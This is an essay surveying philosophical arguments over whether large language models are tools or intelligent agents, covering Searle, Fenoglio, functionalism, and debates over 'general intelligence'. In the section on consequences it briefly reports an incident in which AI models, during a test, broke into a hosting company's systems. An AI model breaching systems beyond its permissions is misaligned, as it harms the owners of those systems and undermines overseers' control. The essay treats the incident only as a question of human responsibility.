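In their 2026 paper, Farrell and Shalizi restate the thesis in stronger words, calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Ryle's visitor made a similar mistake when he went looking for one more building. People who use chatbots mistake an arrangement of many people's work for another person. People also talk about markets and states as if they had intentions, and the law treats companies as persons. Farrell and colleagues connect this habit with storytelling and call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

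The charge of confusion applies to large models, not to machines in general. The *Science* paper concedes that there is "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system could not have an agent's abilities, since human brains have them. It adds that some AI systems, in robotics for example, attempt something similar, but in March 2025 it judged all of these to be very far from human abilities.

This makes the position more moderate than the phrase "category error" suggests, since it allows AGI by another route. But it's unclear how the argument applies if engineers add a memory, instruments and a new method of training to a large model. If the result is still a large model, the argument covers it whatever it can do, which seems to settle the question by definition. If it isn't, engineers may be able to turn the tool into an agent by adding parts, and the difference in kind is no longer a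 basis for predicting what the companies adding them will achieve.

Farrell and Shalizi don't resolve this, and they may not need to, because their interest is mainly in institutions. They argue that even something that "loosely approximates AGI" would produce lossy summaries and could not replace a bureaucracy as enthusiasts hope. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation shows how much of one is worth how much of the other, so a cleverer official would face the same conflict. This is a good reason to think AGI would not end politics. But the same reasoning applies however intelligent the machine is, so it is no reason to call the machine a tool.

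### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also regard AI as a tool, though they do compare it with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate at present nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They expect those effects to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even if the models improve quickly.

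This argument rests on the view, set out in the follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, not because of biology. Someone from the prehistoric savanna, brought to the present, could not forecast an election. A modern forecaster with much the same brain can, because she has polls, statistics and a computer. On this view, AI is another such tool, so progress in AI increases what people can do as well as what machines can do.

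Narayanan and Kapoor infer that machines will seldom far outperform people. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Narayanan distinguishes tasks by what limits performance. Chess is limited by computation, so a machine that calculates more keeps playing better. Medical research is limited by knowledge, and thinking faster helps little when nobody yet knows what a drug does to patients. He thinks most tasks are not like chess. As a test, he and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, since such teams can already extract nearly all the information in the data.

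One difficulty with this view is that an AI can use tools too. A harness can give a model a search engine, a statistics package and the same polls that the forecaster has. If ability comes mostly from tools, the model should gain from them much as a person does, and it is no longer clear what the person contributes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will increasingly specify what AI should do and keep it under control. That is a sensible division of labour, but a claim about who should be in charge doesn't show that those people will supply the ability.

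*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* takes Narayanan to expect, within a few decades, systems that could substitute for people in much of what they do, and calls "normal" the wrong word for something so close to AGI. The *guide* partly answers both by saying that the thesis concerns the long chain of causes between a more capable model and a changed society, and was never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Read this way, the thesis survives the criticism, but it is also compatible with the models being generally intelligent.

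The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yet Stalin's power came from his position and from the people who obeyed him. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a very intelligent machine need not be a powerful one. But if intelligence and power are separate, a machine's lack of power, money or legal permission is no evidence that it lacks intelligence.

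Another argument is that machines can be intelligent but not superintelligent in any interesting sense. Computers work faster than brains, remember more, and can run many copies of a program at once. On this argument, these advantages make a machine "super-equipped", meaning that it does more of the thinking people already do, and sooner, but no new kind of thinking. That is doubtful, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of thinking. Even if it were true, it would not support the view that models are tools. A machine that thinks as people do, only with better equipment, is an artificial general intelligence by most definitions, so this argument conflicts with the one in *Science*.

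The hope of amplifying people's minds is older than these disputes. In 1956 the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby proposed that machines could amplify intelligence as engines amplify muscle. He thought of problem-solving as selecting the right answer from many possible ones, so a person could state what would count as a solution and leave the selecting to a machine. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed that computers take over that work while people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and judge the results. Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated a trained person, together with language, methods and tools, as the system to improve. All three wanted to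 help people think, but they left the user very different amounts to do. Ashby's user needs only to recognise a solution, so the machine would replace the skill of finding one. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines would eventually do most of the thinking by themselves.

### Learning from other people

People also get most of their abilities from culture. Farrell and colleagues would probably agree, since they think the capacity to learn from others is arguably the secret of humanity's evolutionary success. A lawyer learns contract law largely by reading what others have written, and people still credit her with the skill. So the fact that a model's knowledge came from people does not by itself show that the model lacks the ability to use it.

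Shalizi answers this point with a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Barzun describes intelligence as a private possession that dies with its owner, and intellect as intelligence that a community has stored in signs, rules and habits so that others can use it without repeating the effort. His example is the alphabet. Inventing it took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks large models have absorbed nearly all the formulas and conventions that people write by, and that they offer stored intellect rather than creative intelligence. He does not mean this as an insult. In later slides of *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) describes much of human culture as formulaic too, and says that this is fine.

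The distinction is useful, but it doesn't give us a way to tell whether a given system has only one of the two. Most people are intelligent though they never invent anything comparable to the alphabet. Their intelligence shows when a formula no longer works, such as when a road is closed and they work out another way home. If that is the test for people, it should also apply to models.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, understand intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include other agents, language and technology. If the context changes enough, the agent usually can no longer perform the task. On this account, a lawyer without books and colleagues is a poor example of human intelligence, and it would be odd to judge a model without its software while letting the lawyer keep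 her library.

Farrell and Shalizi have a better reason for thinking that models fall short in cases that no formula covers. They cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compare officials who deal with the public to algorithms that do the same work. An official who meets a case the rules did not foresee uses it to refine her understanding of the policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, possibly with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think large models are not fundamentally different from these algorithms. They have a point, because developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before releasing it. A model will often apply a user's correction for the rest of the conversation, but unless the software around the model saves a note of it, the next user gets the uncorrected model.

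### Trial and error

The description of large models as summaries of human text best fits the earliest ones, because developers now also use reinforcement learning. When the reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof holds, the model can learn to favour methods that were rare or absent in human writing. The *Science* paper mainly discusses reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of answers, and treats it as another way for human judgment to shape the model. That account does not easily apply to rewards from automatic checks, although people still design the problems and the checks.

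Shalizi partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that developers need not make a model match its training text and can deliberately teach it a different distribution. He thinks the possibilities are huge, and gives the example of an artist's image generator that has trained almost exclusively on its own earlier pictures of an invented world. Such a system still came from human culture, but "summary" is becoming a less adequate description of its pictures.

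Models also act for much longer than they did in March 2025, and in a harness they can keep correcting a program for hours. Shalizi's essay gives a reason not to make much of this. He says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He denies that models have goals even in the way that a thermostat does.

The thermostat is an unlucky example for Shalizi. It has a goal in the sense that when an open window cools the room, it turns on the heating until the temperature recovers. A model that produced one answer and stopped did nothing similar, but a coding agent that reruns its tests after every change and repairs the program until they pass corrects disturbances just as a thermostat does. If Shalizi's standard is right, the model and its harness together meet it. He could reply that the goal belongs to the user who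 asked for a working program, but thermostats also get their settings from people.

Building and revising a model of the world is a higher standard, and there is some evidence that AI models can meet it too. In the game worlds of ARC-AGI-3, a system has to act, see what happens, guess at the rules and correct the guess, and GPT-6 Astra scored well at this even under the standard conditions. These worlds are small, and what a model learns in one does not change its parameters, but the result still counts against a flat denial that large models do any of the things on the *Science* paper's list. Farrell and Shalizi emphasise contrary evidence from Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that scaling does not readily fix this. That may help explain why agents are still unreliable on long tasks, but it does not show that models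 are unable to revise their guesses.

Forming new goals is the item with the least evidence. The tests described so far all give the model a task, or at least a game with a goal to discover, and none measures whether it forms goals that no one asked for. Developers also have good reasons not to want models to do this.

Farrell returned to the subject in August 2025, in a passage that *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) reproduces. He granted that models had "certainly improved on various metrics" but kept to the thesis, and remarked that even Sam Altman was playing down AGI. Altman's predictions in 2026 have weakened that remark, though the thesis doesn't depend on it. Farrell hasn't said what a large model would have to do for him to count it as an agent, so it is hard to tell how much any improvement should matter.

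### Whether models only rearrange what people knew

The tool view does not rule out models producing knowledge that nobody had, so an example would not by itself refute it. Farrell and colleagues say that large models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human", and that scientists could use them as maps of unexplored territory. A market price likewise reflects more than any single trader knows. Shalizi notes that markets and scientific disciplines accomplish things that individual minds cannot. He says he has no idea what comparable feats large models might accomplish, if any, but that we may find out.

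Mathematics is the best place to look for new knowledge from AI models, because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever produced it. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that a model can solve research-level problems, and the model is unlikely to have simply looked up the answers. But the mathematicians who set such problems already know the answers, so a correct solution adds nothing to what people know.

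In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI has warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the check, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and worth having. Until specialists have done this for a good number of the manuscripts, it will be unclear how many discoveries they contain.

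If a fair share of them hold up, models do more than retrieve what people have written. Saying that models rearrange it would not show that they are tools, because most human mathematicians do this too. A new proof, whether by a person or a model, usually combines known methods and always follows from accepted axioms.

New theorems would not prove that the model is an agent either, and a story that Shalizi retells shows why. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. So Simon gave his wife, his three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students each a card with the rules for one part of the program. They proved the theorems by following the cards. Nobody in the room had to understand the proof, because the intelligence had gone into writing the cards.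 Credit is harder to assign with a large model, because nobody wrote down the steps it follows. Training produced them from human writing and from the model's own successes and failures.

A person also chose the theorems in 1956, and choosing theorems is closer than proving them to what Farrell and colleagues mean by forming new goals. Deciding which statement is worth proving requires forming a goal, whereas proving a statement that someone else has posed does not. A collection of finished proofs contains little evidence about who or what made that decision.

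## The case that words like "intelligent" do not apply to such systems

Farrell and colleagues base their case on things that large models fail to do, so a model that did them would refute it. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that words such as "thinks" and "understands" do not apply to a machine that only runs a program, however well it performs. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark from the 1930s that "a machine thinks" seems a nonsensical sentence, as though someone had asked "Has the number 3 a colour?" On this view, a harder exam would not help anyone find out whether a model is intelligent. Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to an article in *Nature*, likewise separates what intelligence is from how anyone could detect it.

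The main opponents of this charge are functionalists, who hold that a mental capacity is whatever plays the right causal role, just as a clock is anything that keeps time, whether it uses a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water. On this view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state results from seeing rain or hearing a forecast and leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. A brain state plays that role in people, and functionalists see no reason why a computer's state could not play it too. Good behaviour alone is not enough for them, because a system that looked up ready-made answers might behave well for a while but would lack the inner states that produce good answers to new questions.

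### Answering to a standard

Enzo Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, bases a version of the charge on norms, the standards by which people judge what others say and do. He draws on Wittgenstein and on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, and he accuses believers in AGI of Ryle's category mistake. His argument comes to this:

1. To understand a word or follow a rule is to be answerable to standards within a shared practice.
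2. Being answerable means making commitments that others can challenge, and bearing the consequences when a commitment fails.
3. A language model produces text, but only people judge whether the text is correct, and only people answer for what happens when someone acts on it.
4. Greater capability makes the text more persuasive without making the model answerable for it.

If all this is true, no model understands anything, and none will come to understand by getting better at its work.

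Wittgenstein supports the first premise with a story about a pupil. A teacher trains him to add two, and he writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that", so they don't settle which rule he was following. Fenoglio, who accepts Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, thinks that no other fact about the pupil in isolation settles it either. Writing 1004 is a mistake because people who count, teach counting and correct one another treat it as one.

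Brandom adds that people in conversation keep score of one another's commitments. If an engineer says a bridge is safe, others may ask for her reasons, and they will trust her less if it collapses. Fenoglio contrasts this with a flight controller, the automatic system that keeps an aircraft steady. He says it may be extremely reliable, but it only operates. If it puts the aircraft into a dive, investigators question the manufacturer and the airline but don't ask the controller to justify itself.

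Functionalists can accept that people answer for what models produce and still deny that understanding consists in being answerable. Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed judging machines by conversation, distinguishes rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Turing drew this distinction to meet another objection, but it helps functionalists too. A driver who brakes at a red light is following a rule while her nerves and muscles obey laws of nature. So the fact that a model consists of calculations does not show that it follows no rules. Rapaport makes a similar point when he says that he is both firing neurons and writing an essay.

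This does not persuade Fenoglio, who holds that understanding requires a position among people, which no fact about a model's inner workings could supply. But people can withhold such a position unfairly. Until 1869 English courts refused to hear atheists as witnesses because they could not swear the oath, although they understood what they had seen as well as anyone. Fenoglio could reply that atheists still had standing among their neighbours and employers, but he does not extend the same defence to machines. One group of researchers has found that language models settle on shared conventions when they interact with one another. Fenoglio says these count as norms only if people adopt them at some stage. It is hard to see why people must be involved unless only they can set norms, which is part of what he has to prove.

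Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the position they lack. If so, a model might begin to understand contract law on the day people started holding it to its promises, even though its parameters had not changed and it reviewed contracts no better than before. That sounds like a change in the model's status, whereas people usually mean an ability when they speak of understanding.

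### Creatures and components

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker had brains in view, more than computers, when they published *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They objected to scientists who say that the brain thinks, decides or interprets what the eyes send it. A woman walks by using her legs, but her legs do not go for a walk. In the same way, she could not think without her brain, but it is she who thinks. Bennett and Hacker call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Someone who extends their argument to AI can put it like this:

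1. Psychological words get their sense from what living creatures do, such as searching for something, hesitating or losing interest.
2. A component of a creature does none of these things, though the creature may need the component in order to do them.
3. It therefore makes no sense to say that a component thinks.
4. A large model is not a living creature, and at most it resembles a component of one.

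It would follow that "the model thinks" makes no sense either.

The last premise is the weakest. A brain is part of a person, but a robot is not part of anything in that way, nor is a model in a harness that lets it search, check its results and change course. The point about parts does not apply to such systems, so the argument depends entirely on the requirement that the whole be alive. Wittgenstein's remark, on which Bennett and Hacker build, is less strict. He says that people can say something sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being, or resembles or behaves like one. A chatbot that only produces text may resemble a human being too little to qualify, but resemblance is a matter of degree, and engineers can increase it.

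Functionalists also doubt that the present use of a word can settle what machines can do. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport points out that the word "computer" had already changed in this way. In Turing's 1936 paper it meant a person who calculates, but by 1950 he was writing about both human and digital computers. Words can also spread by becoming looser, though, and nobody thinks a smartphone is smart in the way a clever child is. So neither the older usage nor a change in it would prove whether machines can understand.

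Bertrand Meyer (2026), in *Yes AI is intelligent, prove me wrong*, mocks the demand that machine intelligence be like ours. By that standard, he says, an Airbus cannot fly, because it does not flap its wings. Fenoglio draws the opposite conclusion from aeroplanes, arguing that they fly without being birds, so two things can do the same job and still differ in nature. Both are right about aeroplanes, because "flies" describes what a thing does and "bird" describes what kind of animal it is. The dispute is about which of these words "intelligent" resembles. Ryle's account, on which "intelligent" mostly describes how people do things, puts it closer to "flies".

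### Borrowed meaning

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, which he cannot read. The book tells him which characters to send out in reply to which others, and the replies are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle still does not understand a word. He concludes that a computer running a program does not understand either:

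1. A computer running a program rearranges symbols according to their shapes.
2. Rearranging symbols by shape does not tell whoever does it what they mean, as the man in the room shows.
3. The people who write the program and read its output do know what the symbols mean.
4. So the symbols have meaning for those people and none for the computer.

A blue line on a map stands for a river because people draw it and read it that way, and adding detail would not give the map any understanding of rivers.

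The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates Searle's narrow conclusion, that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, from a broader one, that human minds are not programs running on brains. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine, but he thought brains have causal powers that programs lack.

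The usual answer is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, leave the room and do all the work in his head, and he would understand no more than before. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* instead denies that Searle's phrase "only a syntax but no semantics" is true of large language models. Training gives each fragment of a word a long list of numbers, and fragments that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. Unlike a rule book about shapes, the lists therefore reflect something of what words mean. But Searle could reply that the man in the room might do all the multiplications by hand and still not know what the notes were about.

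Rapaport gives a more radical answer in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002). He argues that semantics, the study of how symbols relate to what they mean, can become part of syntax, the study of how symbols relate to one another. Rivers are outside the mind, so to connect the word "river" with them, a mind has to connect its representation of the word with another representation that came from seeing or touching a river. Both representations are inside the mind, so the connection is a relation among inner symbols, and a computer can have such relations.

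Rapaport's main example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. As a child she could copy the letters that her teacher spelled into her hand, but she did not know what they were for. One day in 1887 her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other, and Keller connected the word with the water. Rapaport argues that she escaped from a Chinese room by linking one inner representation to another. The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics", so they do not address each other's claims. Rapaport replied in *Yes, She Was!* (2010) that Ford had misunderstood him. Ford's objection still has some force, because Searle would never have agreed that the feel of cold water is a symbol.

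Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a mind's inner states relate to one another, and that language models probably capture important aspects of it. Someone can understand "nephew" through its relations to "brother", "sister" and "son" without having met one. If they are right, a description of the hardware cannot show whether a model's symbols mean anything to it. Researchers have to use experiments to examine how its inner states are related.

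The psychologist Stevan Harnad worried that someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would go from one unknown word to another forever. A model with a camera and an arm can escape this loop, much as Keller did. Searle replied to the robot argument that the camera's signals would only be more symbols for the man in his Chinese room to rearrange. But the eye also sends the brain only electrical signals, and Searle never explained which powers of the brain turn these into meaning.

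The comparison with a map also becomes less convincing once the machine uses the map. Some robot vacuum cleaners draw a plan of a flat, correct it when somebody moves the sofa, and steer by it. If the plan is wrong, the machine hits the sofa, whether or not anyone looks at the plan. Fenoglio responds to a more ambitious version of this idea, Yann LeCun's proposal for machines that learn to predict what will happen around them and keep only the details that matter for the task. Fenoglio says that engineers decide what matters, so people still determine whether a representation is correct. Engineers do decide the vacuum cleaner's task, but once that task is to get round the sofa, the sofa's position determines whether the plan is correct.

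### A machine that takes correction

Suppose a law firm reviews contracts using a model and software that saves the model's notes. The model approves a penalty clause, and a partner says the courts would not enforce it. The model explains why it approved the clause, accepts the correction and saves a note. A month later, it flags a clause with the same fault, worded differently, in another client's contract. When a junior lawyer then wrongly corrects the model, it cites the relevant case and does not change its assessment.

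Fenoglio's criterion concerns the system's position among people, so no behaviour could meet it, and he says that this is "by design rather than by evasion". Yet a trainee at the same firm might do exactly what the model does. The partner signs for her work too, and her colleagues say that she understands penalty clauses because she takes the correction, explains herself and catches the next case. Unlike the model, she can lose her job, which is relevant to whether it is fair to blame her but does not explain how she spotted the second clause.

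The reasons the model gives are a harder test for functionalists. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" when "a spring day" might do as well, and the machine answering, "It wouldn't scan." He thought people would accept a machine that could keep this up. Rapaport describes a real case in which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns for the mathematician Vera T. Sós in a translation, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was the reason and not just further plausible-sounding text. The same doubt arises about people, since some patients who have had surgery to separate their brain hemispheres confidently give plainly invented explanations of their own actions.

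Rapaport concludes that everyone should treat explanations with caution, whoever or whatever gives them. A functionalist can ask for more, because a real reason has to play a causal role. If "Vera" produced the pronouns, telling the model that this Vera is a man should change them. Researchers can also intervene directly. In an experiment Fenoglio discusses, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's calculations and checked whether the model's reports about its own state reflected it. They sometimes did, but very unreliably. So a functionalist who credits the contract model with reasons still needs evidence about its inner workings, and would have to withdraw the claim if those reasons had no effect on what it did.

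### A pupil taught by rote

Suppose a student can recite the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, word for word, because a teacher drilled her in it. She cannot say why any step follows, and she would recite a version with a mistake just as readily. Nobody would say she understands the proof, even though she is a living creature and belongs to a community whose members can mark her wrong and hold her to what she says.

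Defenders of the charge can reply that they meant being alive and answerable to be necessary for understanding, not sufficient. But then they have to say what the student lacks. The natural answer is that she can't explain the steps, find a flaw or adapt the proof to a new problem. The arguments from norms and from parts and wholes don't show that a machine could not have these abilities. Turing had such pupils in mind when he compared his test to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether someone has understood a thing or "learnt it parrot fashion".

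Searle's argument accounts for the student better, since the man in the room resembles a perfect rote learner. Her ignorance shows after a few questions, but his never shows in his written replies, so a functionalist will look for it elsewhere. If someone asks him in Chinese to shut the window, he will write a courteous reply and leave the window open. The Chinese characters have no connection with what he sees, wants and does, and functionalists can cite this to explain why he does not understand. This also suggests why the example is weaker against a machine whose symbols do guide its actions.

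But the example counts against judging by output alone, because a credulous judge who hears one recitation would pass the student. Rapaport holds that inner processes matter only if the output falls short, and that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholding judge". He sees the risk, though, and recommends incredulous judges who know what intelligence involves and keep probing. He thinks present language models fail by that standard, but he sees no scientific reason why a later system must fail too.

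### What would follow if the charge succeeded

A survey by Millière and a colleague (2026) traces the disputes over language models to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which are unlikely to end soon. If Fenoglio is right, nobody should call a model intelligent, and a company that promised to build artificial general intelligence would be promising something that makes no sense. But it would not follow that a model must fail at any particular task. Fenoglio says the objection holds at every level of capability, so it applies whether a model can run a laboratory or cannot even add. METR's time horizons would still measure the same hours of work, and someone who expects AGI by 2028 could keep the forecast under another name.

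Fenoglio's practical conclusion is that responsibility always stays with people. He applies it to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had set the objective and the permissions, he says, so people had to answer for the breach. That is sensible, but courts could reach the same result without any theory of meaning. His argument doesn't support his further claim that training alone can never fully eliminate hallucinations, because a tool can be reliable without being answerable to anyone, like a pocket calculator that almost never gets a sum wrong.

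Shreya Ishita's *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (2026) proposes that robust general intelligence may require a system to have something at stake. Sugar means food to a bacterium, which could die if it mistook poison for food, whereas a false statement has no consequences for the language model that makes it. Ishita does not claim that only living things can have such stakes, but she expects models without them to keep failing at unfamiliar reasoning. She cites a plateau in their scores on the ARC-AGI tests that preceded ARC-AGI-3. That evidence is out of date, since ARC Prize, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original version.

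Her other example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned in training that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may fail to name Pfeiffer's son. Ishita says that larger models still fail this way on facts they have not seen before. Berglund and colleagues, who discovered the effect, also found that models could reverse such a fact when it appeared in the prompt. This suggests that the problem is how training stores facts, rather than an inability to grasp that the relation runs both ways.

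## Whether there is such a thing as general intelligence

Searle and Fenoglio object to calling a machine intelligent, while other critics reject the word "general", which they think is as wrong for people as for machines. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, yet human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

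This dispute does not divide people in the same way as the dispute over when AGI will arrive. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both men said the large language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis has since said AGI is possible within five years.

### Specialists who feel like generalists

LeCun set out his case at length with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at walking and handling objects, which engineers have found very hard to program, but poor at chess, which was much easier to program.

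Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary chess software beats him, so they think he is good at chess only compared with other people. But his losing to software shows that people's level of ability can be low, not that their range of abilities is narrow. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

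*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a better example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut the nerve in infancy and fitted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random order. Every signal would still arrive, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would end up far apart. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain is wired to compare neighbours. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn equally well from normal pictures and pictures scrambled in this way. Nobody has tried the surgery, but learning to see with scrambled signals is plausibly a task that a machine could manage and a person could not.

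So human ability has limits that people rarely notice, but these don't by themselves make "general" the wrong word for it. A shop that sells flour, nails and fishing line is called a general store even though it doesn't sell everything. The AI researcher François Chollet likewise says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is one only if "general" has to mean "universal". They also argue, more practically, that researchers who take people as their model of generality will try to copy them and will neglect useful tasks that no person can do.

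### Speed of learning as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should describe something feasible, be consistent, and give researchers a way to measure progress. They find that the common definitions all fail at least one requirement. They say that defining AGI by the versatility of a well-educated adult is inconsistent because no adult's abilities are general. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", fails because the list of such work keeps growing and testers could never finish checking it.

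The complaint about the educated adult is again about a word. The same definition under another name would still describe something engineers could try to build and test. The complaint about the charter is more serious because it would hold whatever OpenAI called its goal.

In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. If one system needs a week to learn to read a new kind of medical scan better than radiologists do, and another needs a year, the first ranks higher even if the second started with more skills. This measure shows how well a system takes on unfamiliar tasks, which scores on familiar tests may not show.

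They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program, succeeded by concentrating on predicting the shapes of proteins, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well. But they make an exception for systems that send each job to a specialised part of themselves, as some large language models already do in some form. Someone who owned such a system could use it for both jobs, which is most of what anyone wants from generality.

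Their own goal is open to the same objection they raise against the charter. "Any task people can do" is also an endless list, so someone has to choose which tasks to time, and they leave it to others to decide which tasks count as useful. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at anything they do would also, once it had learned, meet most of the definitions they reject. So if we take their advice and drop the word "general", we still have no reason to think that engineers are any further from what Altman and Amodei describe.

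### Abilities that compete

Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists because she thinks that mental abilities trade off against one another. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she describes her son at the age of two with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged it and turned it over, and many of his experiments got none of it into his mouth. He was exploring, or finding out what happens, whereas an adult who wants lunch exploits what she already knows. A learner who gives a lot of weight to existing beliefs acts efficiently but is slow to learn from surprises, so no single amount of weight is best for both acting and learning. In a lecture at the Santa Fe Institute, Gopnik assigned exploration mainly to childhood, exploitation to adulthood, and caring for others and passing on culture to old age.

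She compares general intelligence with life. Nineteenth-century researchers looked for the one thing that makes living matter alive, and their successors found many different processes instead.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor wants scientists to stop using the concept. In the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she compares it to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. Instead of asking when AGI will arrive, she would ask which abilities people and the planet need but do not yet have.

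Chemists gave up phlogiston because metals gain weight when they burn, which is odd if something is leaving them, and oxygen explained the gain. For the comparison with general intelligence to hold, a list of separate abilities would have to be a better explanation of what people and machines can do than a general ability is. Vallor is confident that it would be, but the comparison doesn't supply the evidence.

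4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts most of her argument but still defends the term. There is no science of word processing, and typewriters, editors and spelling checkers have little in common. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and the product changed what secretaries do. AGI could likewise be a product that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them. This rescues a definition like the charter's, but the name of a product explains nothing, whereas phlogiston was supposed to explain why things burn. If "AGI" only means a bundle of tasks, it gives no reason to expect that a system that has mastered most of them will soon master the rest.

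### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. According to the theorems, no method of learning or searching beats any other on average over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. A traveller finds three kinds of berry, A, B and C. She eats A, learns that it is safe, and has to predict whether B and C are safe too. There are four possibilities. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three ways of guessing.

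| What B and C really are | Guess that both are safe, like A | Guess that both are poisonous | Guess that only B is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Only B safe | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only C safe | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No cleverer rule would help, because any guess about B or C is right in two rows and wrong in two. An AI that contained many algorithms and chose among them would do no better, though Yampolskiy suggests that it could avoid the theorem's limit. A program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so it would also average 50 per cent on the berries.

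The result depends on giving all four rows equal weight, which means assuming that A carries no information about B and C. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows how strange that assumption is. If we made it about the sky, we would have to think that green was as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

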